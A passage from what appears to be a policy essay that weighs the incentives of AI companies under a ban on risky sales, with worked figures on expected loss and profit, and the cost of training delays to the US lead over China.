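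The rule would not replace the revenue from sales that are banned for everyone. If the yearly chance of disaster were 0.3% instead of 0.6%, each company would make $2 billion a year, after subtracting its expected loss, if both sold, and nothing under a ban. Society would still gain from the ban, which would prevent $30 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion in profit. But both companies would have reason to lobby against it or support a weaker version. This part of the conflict is between the industry and everyone else, and an agreement among companies can't settle it.

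Companies not covered by the rule could also take the sales. Amodei says one reason to oppose a general pause is the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If a US company built two frontier models a year and lost 9 to 14 days on each, the delays would use up about three to four weeks of that lead each year. A rule that stopped training for six months could use up all of it.
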